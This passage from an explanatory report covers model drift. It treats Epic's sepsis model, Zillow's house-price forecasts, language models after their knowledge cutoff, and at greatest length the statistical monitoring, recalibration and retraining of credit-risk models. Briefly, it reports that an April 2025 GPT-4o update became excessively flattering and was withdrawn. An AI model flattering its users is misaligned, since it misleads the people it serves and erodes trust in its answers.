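Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, call those alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had pointed to a bacterial infection could now be a sign of Covid-19, which would be concept drift. But the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and Covid-19 patients were often gravely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have identified people in danger. There is solid evidence that the model's output changed within weeks and that staff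 could not cope with it, but how much accuracy the model lost is unknown.

### Decay and tests that never matched real use

Epic's sepsis model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Ageing in use can explain little of that difference, because Epic released the model in 2018.

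A fall from a published figure to a current one has two parts:

total loss = test gap + decay,

where the test gap is the AUC in the pre-release test minus the AUC at first use, and decay is the AUC at first use minus the AUC now. The test gap can include changes between the training period and release, which for a credit model can be several years. The rest of it comes from a test that did not resemble the model's actual job.

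The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release about the study, gives two reasons for the test gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed, but a warning is useful only before they notice. Retraining on newer records with the same labels would repeat the error.

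Later evidence also suggests that the low AUC wasn't caused by the model's age. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original version again at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, no worse than at Michigan years before, although this study defined sepsis differently. In these results, AUC varied more between hospitals than over time.

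Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital system tuned on its own records. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 at the same four places. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, over four years after the Michigan results appeared.

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) shows both parts of the loss in the same results. Yang's team could not obtain Epic's model, so they built substitutes from the kinds of features it uses, with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. One was a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements hour by hour.

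| How the network was trained and tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on a random split of 2008–2019 | 0.787 |
| Trained on 2008–2010, tested on other patients from 2008–2010 | 0.729 |
| Same model, tested on 2011–2013 | 0.723 |
| Same model, tested on 2014–2016 | 0.578 |
| Same model, tested on 2017–2019 | 0.525 |

The total loss between the random split and the final row is 0.262, of which only 0.204 is decay. The other 0.058 was already present in the model's own period, and part of it probably reflects a smaller training set.

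Most of the decay came from a change in diagnosis codes. In October 2015, the hospital replaced the ninth edition of the standard codes with the tenth, and the network became nearly useless because it had learned only the old ones. When Yang and colleagues retrained it without any diagnosis codes, its AUC for 2017–2019 was 0.671. Removing the codes barely affected accuracy on the random split, where the AUC was 0.783.

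In the LendingClub study, too, an analyst who looked only at the later loans might mistake an existing fault for drift. The random forests gave predictions that were too extreme for the 2016 loans, but Shoeibi and colleagues found the same fault, slightly worse, on the held-out loans from 2013.

### Zillow's house-price forecasts

Zillow, a US property website, started buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. It based its offers on forecasts of what each house would sell for months later. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. On 2 November, it announced that it would close the business, lay off about a quarter of its staff and reduce the stated value of its houses by $304 million. Rich Barton, its chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices.

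US house prices kept rising that autumn, but more slowly than in the spring. A company that hopes to earn a few per cent on each house can lose money if prices rise by less than it predicted. On Barton's account, a change in the market made the forecasts wrong.

Other accounts put less of the blame on the model. In November 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow managers trying to catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival, had raised offers to win more houses. Shareholders who sued Zillow made similar claims. If these accounts are right, much of the loss came from an overlay, a manual adjustment to a model's output. Opendoor kept buying houses after Zillow stopped, so the market had not made the business impossible, although Opendoor lost heavily when prices dropped in 2022.

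The forecasts could also have passed every test and still led to losses in an unchanged market. Suppose half of a buyer's valuations are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so the average error is zero. Owners who know what their houses are worth refuse the low offers and accept the high ones, so the buyer overpays by 5% on every house it buys. A test on all houses would miss this because it would include the houses whose owners refused. Lenders face the same problem when a borrower with several offers takes the cheapest, which tends to come from the lender that has underestimated the risk most.

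Changing prices, deliberate overbidding and selection by sellers probably all contributed. Without Zillow's original forecast for each house, outsiders can't tell how much of the loss each one caused. The case is weak evidence that models lose accuracy quickly, but better evidence that a business with thin margins has no room for error from any source.

### Language models after their training data ends

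A large language model learns from text up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), most providers then don't change the weights of a named version, which are the numbers that determine its answers. A language model resembles an old credit model in this respect.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) describes the Daily Oracle, a test made up of forecasting questions that a program generates from each day's news. Models' accuracy declined significantly over questions dated from January 2020 to December 2024. Giving the models recent news articles raised their accuracy, but it still declined over time. Some of the decline came before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so missing knowledge doesn't explain all of it. Older events may be easier for models because people have had longer to write about them. The questions also differ from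 month to month, and some months' questions may be harder.

The effect is smaller on medical cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares 38 models' scores on a full set of cases with their scores on cases published after their cutoffs. Thirty-two of the models scored lower on the newer cases, by at most 3.99%. Because the full set includes the newer cases, the comparison understates the difference between older and newer cases.

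These drops reflect both outdated knowledge and a flaw in the test. Some of the older cases may have been in the training data, so a model could score well on them by memorising the answers. Its score would then fall on new cases even if medicine hadn't changed. Outdated knowledge is a separate problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a study of eight models whose accuracy fell sharply on medical questions that required an up-to-date answer, often because they repeated the conclusions of older research.

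According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff date its provider states, which would make the model seem to stay accurate for longer than it does. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Stadie showing that the measured decline after the cutoff depends on how researchers build the test. A single rate of decay for language models would therefore mean little.

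Supplying missing facts doesn't solve the whole problem either. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models did better on scientific events when they were given relevant background from before the cutoff. Missing knowledge accounted for most of their shortfall on events before the cutoff. On later events, the shortfall was often larger even with the background, because the models still had to work out what would happen next. *Asking For An Old Friend* describes evidence that newer models, although more capable, often lose accuracy faster on questions about the future. The older model isn't necessarily a better choice, though, because a model that starts with a higher score has more accuracy to lose.

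A model's behavior can also change suddenly when its provider releases a new version under the same name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers dropped from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said its pre-release tests had mostly looked good. A business that had validated the earlier version would have been using a different model without changing anything itself, and its old test results would not be evidence about the replacement, even if outside conditions had stayed the same.

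### How fast models fail, and which part fails first

These cases show no standard rate of decay. The sepsis model's alerts changed within three weeks, while the LendingClub models still ranked borrowers well after three years. Even slow losses can matter. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019, it missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms per 100 admissions than its earlier results implied. Only 11 of those 100 patients had sepsis, so one more missed case is a substantial loss.

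Whether ranking or calibration fails first depends on how broad the change is. A shock that raises everyone's odds of default in the same proportion damages calibration but doesn't change the ranking. A change to one influential feature can ruin the ranking, as the new diagnosis codes did in Boston. Mortgage lending had both kinds of change. Default rates moved for nearly everyone, and a large loan relative to the house price lost most of its power to predict default. There is little evidence on which failure is more common, because few of these studies measured both ranking and calibration. Yang and colleagues reported only AUC, and Vela and colleagues reported only squared error.

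Decay can also look more gradual than it is. The Boston network's AUC fell from 0.723 to 0.578 and then to 0.525, but the middle figure covers 2014–2016, and the codes changed in October 2015. That figure averages 21 months with the old codes and 15 with the new ones, so a sudden drop looks gradual. The same would happen with the invented lender if it reported defaults by year and layoffs began partway through one.

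Some changes are temporary. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a hospital's models for predicting deaths around surgery. In the first wave, the number of planned operations fell and patients arrived in worse health, but after the second wave the mix of patients was almost back to normal. Retraining the models on first-wave patients alone would have fitted them to conditions that lasted only a few months.

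## How can a lender tell that its model has stopped working?

A lender learns about new loans in stages. For loans granted in the first quarter of 2027, the invented lender knows the applicants' features and scores by the end of March. By the end of September, it knows who missed payments in the first six months, but it must wait until the end of March 2029 to know who defaulted within two years. The early evidence arrives in time to prevent losses but reveals little about whether the PDs are right. Defaults test the PDs directly, but a bad year for the economy can push defaults above the predicted number even if the model isn't faulty.

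### Changes in applicants and their scores

The earliest check compares current applicants with those in the training data. Banks use such comparisons to validate a model "to some extent" before outcomes are available, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain. The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands, by one feature or by score, and calculates

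PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share), summed over all bands.

The PSI is zero if no band's share has changed, and a change in either direction increases it. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. When the invented lender's mix moves from 80/20 to 60/40, the PSI is

(−0.2 × ln 0.75) + (0.2 × ln 2) = 0.0575 + 0.1386 = 0.196.

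The table compares this change with three others from earlier sections, including the payment holidays that hid the missed payments of 500 risky borrowers. The lender's planned margin is 2 in every case.

| | Riskier people apply | Payment holidays hide missed payments | Risk rises in both bands | Bands reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI of the scores | 0.196 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| Average PD | 11% | 7.25% | 8% | 8% |
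| Defaults that follow | 11% | 8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| Margin per 100 lent | +2.00 | +1.55 | −0.88 | −1.84 |

The PSI is highest for the only change that leaves the margin intact and zero for the two that turn it into a loss. The 2020 paper *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* treats a shift in the inputs as a possible early sign of concept drift when outcomes arrive late. That is reasonable when one event changes both the inputs and their relationship to default, as layoffs may, but a stable PSI is not evidence that the PDs are still right.

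Forrest and Djurovic report the same mismatch in their artificial portfolio. The shift that barely changed the refitted scorecard had a PSI of 0.75, while the one that reduced a feature's weight almost to zero had a PSI of 0.005. In such cases they would replace the PSI with a sum of the changes in each group's size, weighted by how much growth in that group would alter the fitted model. A lender could calculate this as soon as applications came in, but like the PSI, it would miss a rise in risk if the mix of applicants stayed the same.

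The usual PSI thresholds also stay the same regardless of the number of applicants and bands. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of new applicants), if the training sample is much larger. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 0.18. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census data that had not changed, with ten bands and an alarm at a PSI of 0.2. With 50 people a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 150 it went off on about 12 days, and with 250 on fewer than one.

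For a large lender, by contrast, a PSI threshold of 0.1 can be too lenient. With ten bands and 10,000 applicants, chance produces an average PSI of only 0.0009, so a lender using that threshold would ignore shifts a hundred times larger. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes treating the PSI as a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms. But a test on a large sample detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%.

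The lender therefore has to decide how large a change matters, and a simpler measure may help. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the old and new shares in each band. When the shares move from 80/20 to 60/40, the overlap is 60% + 20% = 80%. Unlike the PSI, the overlap does not become infinite when a band that used to have applicants now has none.

Recorded features can change even when the same kinds of people are applying. Suppose a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign. Every file then shows an extra enquiry, and a model that counts enquiries will rate people as riskier although nothing about them has changed. A lender that watches only the average PD can also miss changes that cancel out, such as when one feature raises PDs and another lowers them.

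### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Some methods estimate how well a model will perform on new applicants whose outcomes are still unknown. In importance weighting, the lender gives each old loan a weight equal to its band's new share divided by its old share. For the move to 60/40, safe loans get a weight of 0.75 and risky loans a weight of 2. The 400 old defaults in each band then count as 300 and 800, for a total of 1,100, exactly the number of defaults that follows.

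The estimate is right only because each band's default rate stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies this as a common assumption of performance estimation methods. When risk rises in both bands or the bands reverse, the mix stays at 80/20 and every weight is 1. The method then predicts a default rate of 8% and an AUC of 0.66, even though the default rates within the bands have changed.

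Other methods replace this assumption with different ones. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) reviews some of them. One requires the user to specify roughly which features have shifted, another needs a known distribution of outcomes, and a third assumes a particular pattern of independence among the features given the outcome. The paper's own method allows the outcomes and a few features to shift together. A recession may change debts, missed payments and credit enquiries at once, which could be too many features for this method.

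In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and Yang (2025), who work at the lender American Express, adapt statistical process control, a factory technique that raises an alarm when a measured quantity goes outside its normal range. Their method did well in simulations but, like importance weighting, it can't detect a rise in risk that leaves applications and scores unchanged.

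### Early arrears and vintage curves

Missed payments are the first evidence of how borrowers are repaying. A lender groups all the loans it granted in one period into a vintage, then plots a vintage curve, which shows the share of those loans that have defaulted by each month since they were granted. The denominator includes every loan in the vintage, even those still open, so the curve avoids the selection that inflated the recorded default rate in the LendingClub study.

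Suppose 1% of the invented lender's loans normally default by month six and 8% by month 24. If 1.6% of a new vintage has defaulted by month six, and the curve keeps its usual shape, the lender can expect a final rate of 8% × 1.6 = 12.8%. It gets this warning 18 months before the final count.

The warning is less precise than the final count because few borrowers default so early. In a vintage of 1,250 loans, the lender would expect 12 or 13 defaults by month six, but chance alone would produce 20 or more about 3% of the time, even if defaults were independent. Counting loans that are 30 days overdue gives the lender more cases, but many of those borrowers catch up.

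The projection also depends on the curve keeping its shape. Payment holidays delay defaults, so a vintage may look unusually good at month six and deteriorate after the relief ends. A burst of fraud produces many defaults in the first months and fewer later, so multiplying the early excess by eight would overstate the final rate.

Comparing vintages can suggest why defaults have risen. If loans of all ages start defaulting more often in the same month, something probably happened to the economy. If loans granted after a certain date do worse at every age, the lender has probably changed whom it lends to or on what terms. Slow changes are harder to attribute than sudden ones. The calendar date is the date a loan was granted plus its age, so a steady trend in lending standards can look the same as a steady trend in the economy.

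### Applicants who never produce an outcome

A lender never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a model only on approved loans will overestimate its performance, because an earlier model considered those applicants the least risky. Such testing can also underestimate how well a model ranks borrowers. If the invented lender approved only its safe band, every approved borrower would have the same PD and the measured AUC would be 0.5, although the model could still tell the two bands apart.

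The problem is worse if the lender rejected people for reasons missing from its records. When the invented lender phoned employers before lending, 20% of the borrowers it approved in the risky band defaulted, but 23% of the whole band would have defaulted if everyone in it had received a loan. Reweighting the approved borrowers by recorded features cannot correct for that difference.

Kozodoi and colleagues propose assigning each rejected applicant an assumed chance of default, based on prior knowledge. The lender uses these chances to simulate which rejected applicants would default, evaluates the model on all applicants, and averages the results over many simulations. The researchers checked their methods against loans that a lender had approved at random, which few earlier studies had. Their results suggest that using this evaluation to choose an acceptance rate could raise profit by about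 8%. The assumed chances are less reliable when economic conditions change, because the prior knowledge behind them may be as outdated as the model.

A lender can also run its own experiment by approving, at random, some applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose the invented lender approves 200 of them, charges them 14 per 100 lent, and 35% default. It loses 7 per 100 on these loans, or about 0.14 per 100 across a book of 10,200 loans. It learns the default rate among applicants it normally refuses to within about 3.4 percentage points (one standard error), but here too it must wait two years for the outcomes.

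### Finding out why a model ranks borrowers less well

Once defaults are known, the lender can measure how well the model ranks borrowers with the AUC or with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is widely used in consumer credit. For every possible score, the lender calculates the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters who score at or below it. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these two shares. It is 0 if the two groups' scores are distributed identically and 1 if the scores separate the groups completely. The invented lender has half of its defaulters in the risky band but only 17.4% of its non-defaulters, so its KS is 0.33.

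When risk rises in both bands, the KS edges up to 0.34, so like the AUC it doesn't reveal the loss. It drops to 0.04 when the bands reverse, but it can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. If safe applicants grew from 80% to 95% of the total and every PD stayed correct, the risky band would have 17.4% of the defaulters and 4.2% of the non-defaulters, and the difference between those shares would give a KS of 0.13.

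Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, sets out a procedure for separating these causes. It asks what the KS would have been in the old period if the old loans had resembled the new ones:

1. The lender resamples its old and new loans many times to see how much the KS moves by chance. It goes on only if the whole 95% range for the change is worse than a limit set in advance, which is a 20% fall in Wang's examples.
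2. It leaves out products and sales channels that exist in only one of the periods. It then reweights the old loans so that the remaining products have the same shares as in the new period.
3. It trains a second model to tell old loans from new ones by their features, and uses the result to give more weight to old loans that resemble the new ones.
4. If the KS of the reweighted old loans is still well above the new KS, the lender attributes the remaining gap to the model and reviews it.

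In the 95/5 example, the third step gives each old safe loan a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.8 and each old risky loan a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.2. The reweighted old loans have a KS of 0.13, the same as the new loans, so the change in applicants explains the whole drop. If the bands had reversed instead, the mix of applicants would not have changed and every weight would be 1. The old loans' KS would still be 0.33, and the gap between that and the new loans' KS would point to a problem with the model.

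Wang tested the procedure only on simulated data. In one simulation, a risky group grew and the KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting lowered the original KS to 20.7%, correctly identifying the group's growth as the cause. In another, the features stayed the same but predicted default less well. The KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, and reweighting left the original KS almost unchanged at 75.4%.

In that second simulation, the old and new features had identical distributions, so the model that tells them apart should have had an AUC of about 0.5, but its AUC was 0.644. It had probably fitted chance patterns, and the same error on real data could make the weights unreliable. The procedure also starts only after the KS falls, so a lender needs a separate check on the level of defaults.

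### Whether the model is wrong or the year was bad

The invented lender expected 800 defaults among its 10,000 loans and had 1,280. The standard check is the binomial test, which asks how likely such a result would be if the PDs were right and borrowers defaulted independently. With a PD of 8%, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(10,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 27.1.

The excess of 480 is 17.7 standard deviations, so if defaults were independent, the lender could be certain that its PDs were wrong. If the lender accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm, as few as 845 defaults would trigger one. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) lists several alternatives, including the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks all bands together. The paper also notes that assuming independence is flawed because borrowers in the same economy tend to get into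 trouble at the same time.

The one-factor (Vasicek) model described earlier allows for this through the correlation ρ. Across 10,000 loans, borrowers' personal luck nearly averages out, which leaves the shared economic factor. If the long-run default rate is p, the chance of a year with a rate of r or higher is then approximately

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(r)) / √ρ].

For p = 8%, r = 12.8% and ρ = 0.10, this is Φ(−1.04), or 15%. A lender with correct long-run PDs would see a result this bad about one year in seven. With ρ = 0.04, it would happen about one year in fourteen.

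Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, turns the formula around to set alarm levels. To limit false alarms to a share 1 − q of years, the lender sets the alarm at a default rate of

Φ[(√ρ × Φ⁻¹(q) + Φ⁻¹(p)) / √(1 − ρ)].

Tasche suggests two levels, for example q = 95% and q = 99.9%. Results below the first are green, those between the two are yellow, and those above the second are red. For the invented lender the levels are:

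| Correlation ρ | Yellow from | Red from | Chance of 12.8% or more if p is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.4% | 8.8% | Practically none |
| 0.04 | 13.6% | 21.1% | 1 in 14 |
| 0.10 | 17.5% | 32.6% | 1 in 7 |

A result of 12.8% is well inside the red zone if defaults are independent, but green under either of the other assumptions. The conclusion depends almost entirely on ρ, which the lender cannot observe and must estimate from a short history of yearly default rates. Tasche thought 0.05 appropriate for Germany and would not go above 0.24, the highest value in the bank capital rules then being drafted.

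Allowing for correlation between defaults can greatly reduce the number of alarms a test raises. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) examined loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 European banks from 2017 to 2024. The binomial test found PDs too low for 16.7% of the loans by value. That share fell to about 3% when the researchers allowed for correlation between borrowers and from one year to the next. Their simulations suggest that many of the original alarms were false. With ρ = 0.05, a PD of 5% and 10,000 borrowers, the binomial test rejected a correct PD 36.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

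The 3% may be too favourable to the banks. In Casellina and colleagues' version of the model, persistence from year to year also widens the swings in default rates, which raises the alarm levels further. They chose this version to show how far the binomial test can mislead and do not claim that it is more realistic. The banks' PDs were also, on average, about one and a half times the default rates that followed, which gave many banks a cushion against failing the test.

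Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of an error. In one group of 9,493 borrowers, the PD was 1.54% and the default rate was 1.75%. Under the binomial test, all of the group's roughly €29 billion in loans counted as having too low a PD, although the group would have passed if its default rate had been 0.042 percentage points lower.

### Evidence beyond a single year's total

A lender can check whether the economy was bad enough to explain a high default rate. With ρ = 0.10, a default rate of 12.8% requires an economy about one standard deviation worse than average. If unemployment, incomes and interest rates were all near their usual levels that year, the lender has little reason to attribute the defaults to the economy. The comparison is only rough, because the effect of unemployment on defaults has changed over time, for example in US car loans.

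Several years of errors in the same direction are more informative than one. The subprime model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 predicted too few defaults for each of the next three years' loans. With ρ = 0.10, the chances of errors at least as large as these were about 23%, 17% and 13%, so no single year would have raised a yellow alarm. If the years were independent, the chance of all three would be about one in 200. Bad years tend to come together, so the true chance was higher, but the run was still much stronger evidence than any single year. Among the European banks that failed the binomial test in at least five years, almost 85% also failed it in 2024.

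A lender can also look at which borrowers defaulted. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, describes the relationship between predictions and outcomes as

ln(true odds) = α + β × ln(predicted odds).

If α rises, everyone's odds increase by the same factor. The slope β measures how closely outcomes follow the scores. It is 1 if the scores separate borrowers as well as the model predicts, and 0 if they don't separate them at all. Xu shows that once the total number of events is fixed, the chance that a particular set of borrowers accounts for that total depends on β but not on α.

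If a downturn raised the odds of default by the same factor for all of the invented lender's borrowers and produced 1,280 defaults, about 607 of them should be in the risky band. The actual number is 640, so the scores still separate the bands slightly better than expected, and the problem is the level of risk. When the bands reverse, there are 1,440 defaults. A uniform increase in the odds would put about 671 of them in the risky band, but only 240 are there, so a downturn of this kind could not explain the result.

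Xu applied the method to US mortgages from 1999 to 2025, using early repayment as the event instead of default. Simulations with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variation in a regularly retrained model's AUC in the years used to develop the method and 70% in later years, though both estimates are imprecise. A lender that investigated every dip in AUC would therefore often find only changes in the loans and in the number of events. For a model left unchanged after 2015, the method signalled in April 2018 that the slope was falling.

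Defaults may be harder to analyse this way than early repayments. Xu assumes that borrowers' outcomes are independent of each other after allowing for the month's general level. Layoffs in a single industry would break that assumption. A lender that finds β unchanged also still doesn't know whether a higher α will last, which it needs to know before setting prices for the next two years.

### Where to set the alarm

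An alarm that rarely goes off for a sound model will often miss a faulty one. Suppose the invented lender's true long-run default rate has risen to 12.8%. If ρ = 0.10, the yellow alarm is set at 17.5% and would go off in only about one year in five. If ρ = 0.04, it is set at 13.6% and would go off in about two years in five. Meanwhile, the lender would lose an average of 0.88 per 100 lent.

The lender therefore needs a second limit, based on its margin, which is gone when 11.3% of its loans default, whatever the cause. With ρ = 0.10, a lender with correct long-run PDs would exceed that limit about one year in five. Exceeding it is a good reason to review prices and new lending, but not enough to conclude that the model is wrong.

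Frequent checks create more false alarms. If a lender ran 20 independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Xu's method controls this risk with a running score that starts at 1. Each month, the lender multiplies the score by the probability of the observed pattern of outcomes if the slope has fallen too far, divided by its probability if the slope is still acceptable. As long as the slope is acceptable, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however many months the lender keeps checking.

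Such caution delays detection. In Xu's simulations, a related version of this test detected a large drop in the slope 99% of the time, but with a median delay of 45 months. A simpler test took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of the simulations in which only the general level of risk had risen sharply. *KAISEN* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for clinical risk models. Doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms by more than 80%, but the monitor then caught 38 of 48 planted shifts instead of 41, and the average delay before detection rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400.

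## What should be done with a model that has drifted?

Once a lender concludes that its model has drifted, it can fix the model by recalibrating the predicted default probabilities, provided the model still ranks borrowers correctly. If the ranking is wrong, recalibration only makes the predicted total of defaults look right. Some fixes also require loan outcomes that the lender won't have for two years, so it may have to limit its losses before it can repair the model.

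### Matching the remedy to the fault

Recalibration changes the default probabilities attached to a model's scores but keeps its ranking of borrowers. Retraining fits the model again on newer data and can change both the probabilities and the ranking. A manual overlay adjusts the model's output by hand, for example by raising the probability of default by a fifth for everyone who works in restaurants. A lender can also leave the model unchanged but lend less or have staff decide some applications, or it can stop using the model.

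| What has gone wrong | Remedy that fits | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier people apply, but the PDs are still right | Larger reserves, with no change to the model | Outcomes in each band, to confirm the PDs |
| Everyone's risk has risen in roughly the same proportion | Recalibration | Enough defaults to estimate the new level |
| The model ranks borrowers in the wrong order | Retraining | Enough defaults in each group of borrowers |
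| Credit files have changed meaning for a known reason | A repaired feature, or an overlay on the borrowers affected | A way to identify those borrowers |
| Conditions have changed and there are no outcomes yet | Tighter limits, human review or withdrawal | A limit on what it is willing to lose meanwhile |

### Recalibration with a single number

The simplest recalibration adds one number, c, to the log-odds of every PD:

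ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + c.

The lender chooses c so that the average PD equals the default rate it has observed. This multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, as the correction for label shift does. The table shows the effect of this adjustment under each of the two changes that turned the invented lender's margin into a loss, assuming the lender resets its charges to match the new PDs.

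| | Risk rises in both bands | Bands reverse |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Safe band: new PD (true rate) | 8.4% (8%) | 9.6% (15%) |
| Risky band: new PD (true rate) | 30.4% (32%) | 33.6% (12%) |
| All loans: average PD (true rate) | 12.8% (12.8%) | 14.4% (14.4%) |
| Margin per 100 lent, safe band | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Margin per 100 lent, risky band | +1.0 | +14.9 |
| Margin per 100 lent, all loans | +2.0 | +2.0 |

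When risk rises in both bands, adjusting the model by a single number fixes most of the problem. When the safer band becomes the riskier one, the average probability of default (PD) and the average margin are both exactly on target, but the lender is charging 22.1 per 100 to borrowers who cost it 7.2. A rival with a better model would charge those borrowers less, and once they had left, the lender would lose 1.2 per 100 on everyone who remained. Comparing PDs with defaults in each band would reveal the problem sooner.

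Isotonic regression is a more flexible kind of recalibration. It replaces each score with a default rate fitted to recent outcomes, and its only constraint is that a riskier score never gets a lower PD. With the bands reversed, the best fit under this constraint gives everyone a PD of 14.4%. The lender would then charge everyone 10.6 and make money on both bands, but the recalibrated scores would have an AUC of 0.5, so the lender would need a new model to tell borrowers apart.

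Recalibration needs few outcomes. Suppose risk has risen in both bands, and the lender has results for only one vintage of 1,250 loans. If it re-estimates the risky band's PD from that band's 250 loans, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the band's 3.3-point margin for error. Recalibrating with a single shift estimated from all 1,250 loans gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for that band, plus a bias of 1.6 points, because the shift gives a PD of 30.4% when the correct value is 32%. The combined error is about 2.5 points, which is still smaller than 2.9. With results for all 10,000 loans, the separate estimate's standard error falls to 1.0 point, while the shift's bias stays at 1.6 points, so re-estimating each band becomes the better choice.

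### Evidence from simulated drift

Peng and Lessmann (2026) tested recalibration in *Incorporating data drift to perform survival analysis on credit risk*, using mortgages from Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from US lenders. Their survival model estimates the chance that a borrower will fall behind on payments within the next 12 months. They altered the records to create a sudden jump, a slow rise and a yearly cycle in risk. In the sudden case, the share of loans behind on payments in a given month rose from 2.5% to 10%. They also changed interest rates, loan balances and loan-to-value ratios.

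| Simulated drift | AUC, before and after recalibration | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 0.812 | 0.182 | 0.102 |
| Slow rise | 0.836 | 0.168 | 0.131 |
| Yearly cycle | 0.696 | 0.222 | 0.115 |

Isotonic recalibration greatly improved the probabilities but left the AUC unchanged to three decimal places. Peng and Lessmann improved the ranking by adding new information, a feature for how far each balance was ahead of or behind its repayment schedule. This raised the AUC under sudden drift from 0.699 to 0.805.

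The size of the improvement in the Brier score is a poor guide to what a lender could achieve. Peng and Lessmann divided the loans at random into training and testing groups, so both groups covered the same altered period and the recalibration had already used outcomes from after the jump. They also attribute some of the original miscalibration to the imbalance between defaulters and non-defaulters, which is unrelated to drift. They created the extra arrears by switching labels at random within each month. If those switches were independent, a monthly rate of 10% would put about 72% of loans behind at least once in a year, which is unrealistic for mortgages.

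The study also tested two types of decision-tree model that update themselves as data arrive. Their AUCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, well below the recalibrated model's, so a model that updates itself can still rank borrowers badly.

*Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) compares recalibration with refitting in simulated medical data. Recalibrating every quarter gave the best calibration when the yearly rate of events fell from 5% to 2%, while refitting every quarter was best when the rate rose. Models updated only once were well calibrated at some dates, but quarterly updating with either method did better.

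### How often to retrain

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared four maintenance policies on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. A gradient boosting model with ten features scored each year's new loans from 2010 to 2018. The first policy trained the model on loans from before 2010 and did not update it. The second recalibrated it every year on the previous year's loans, using isotonic regression. The third retrained it every year on the previous three years' loans.

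The fourth policy acts only when the features have shifted enough from recent years. After a moderate shift, it recalibrates the model if the calibration error is above a set limit. After a large shift, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if either the AUC or the calibration error is past its limit. Over the nine years, this policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. Rahman and Tabassum assumed retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

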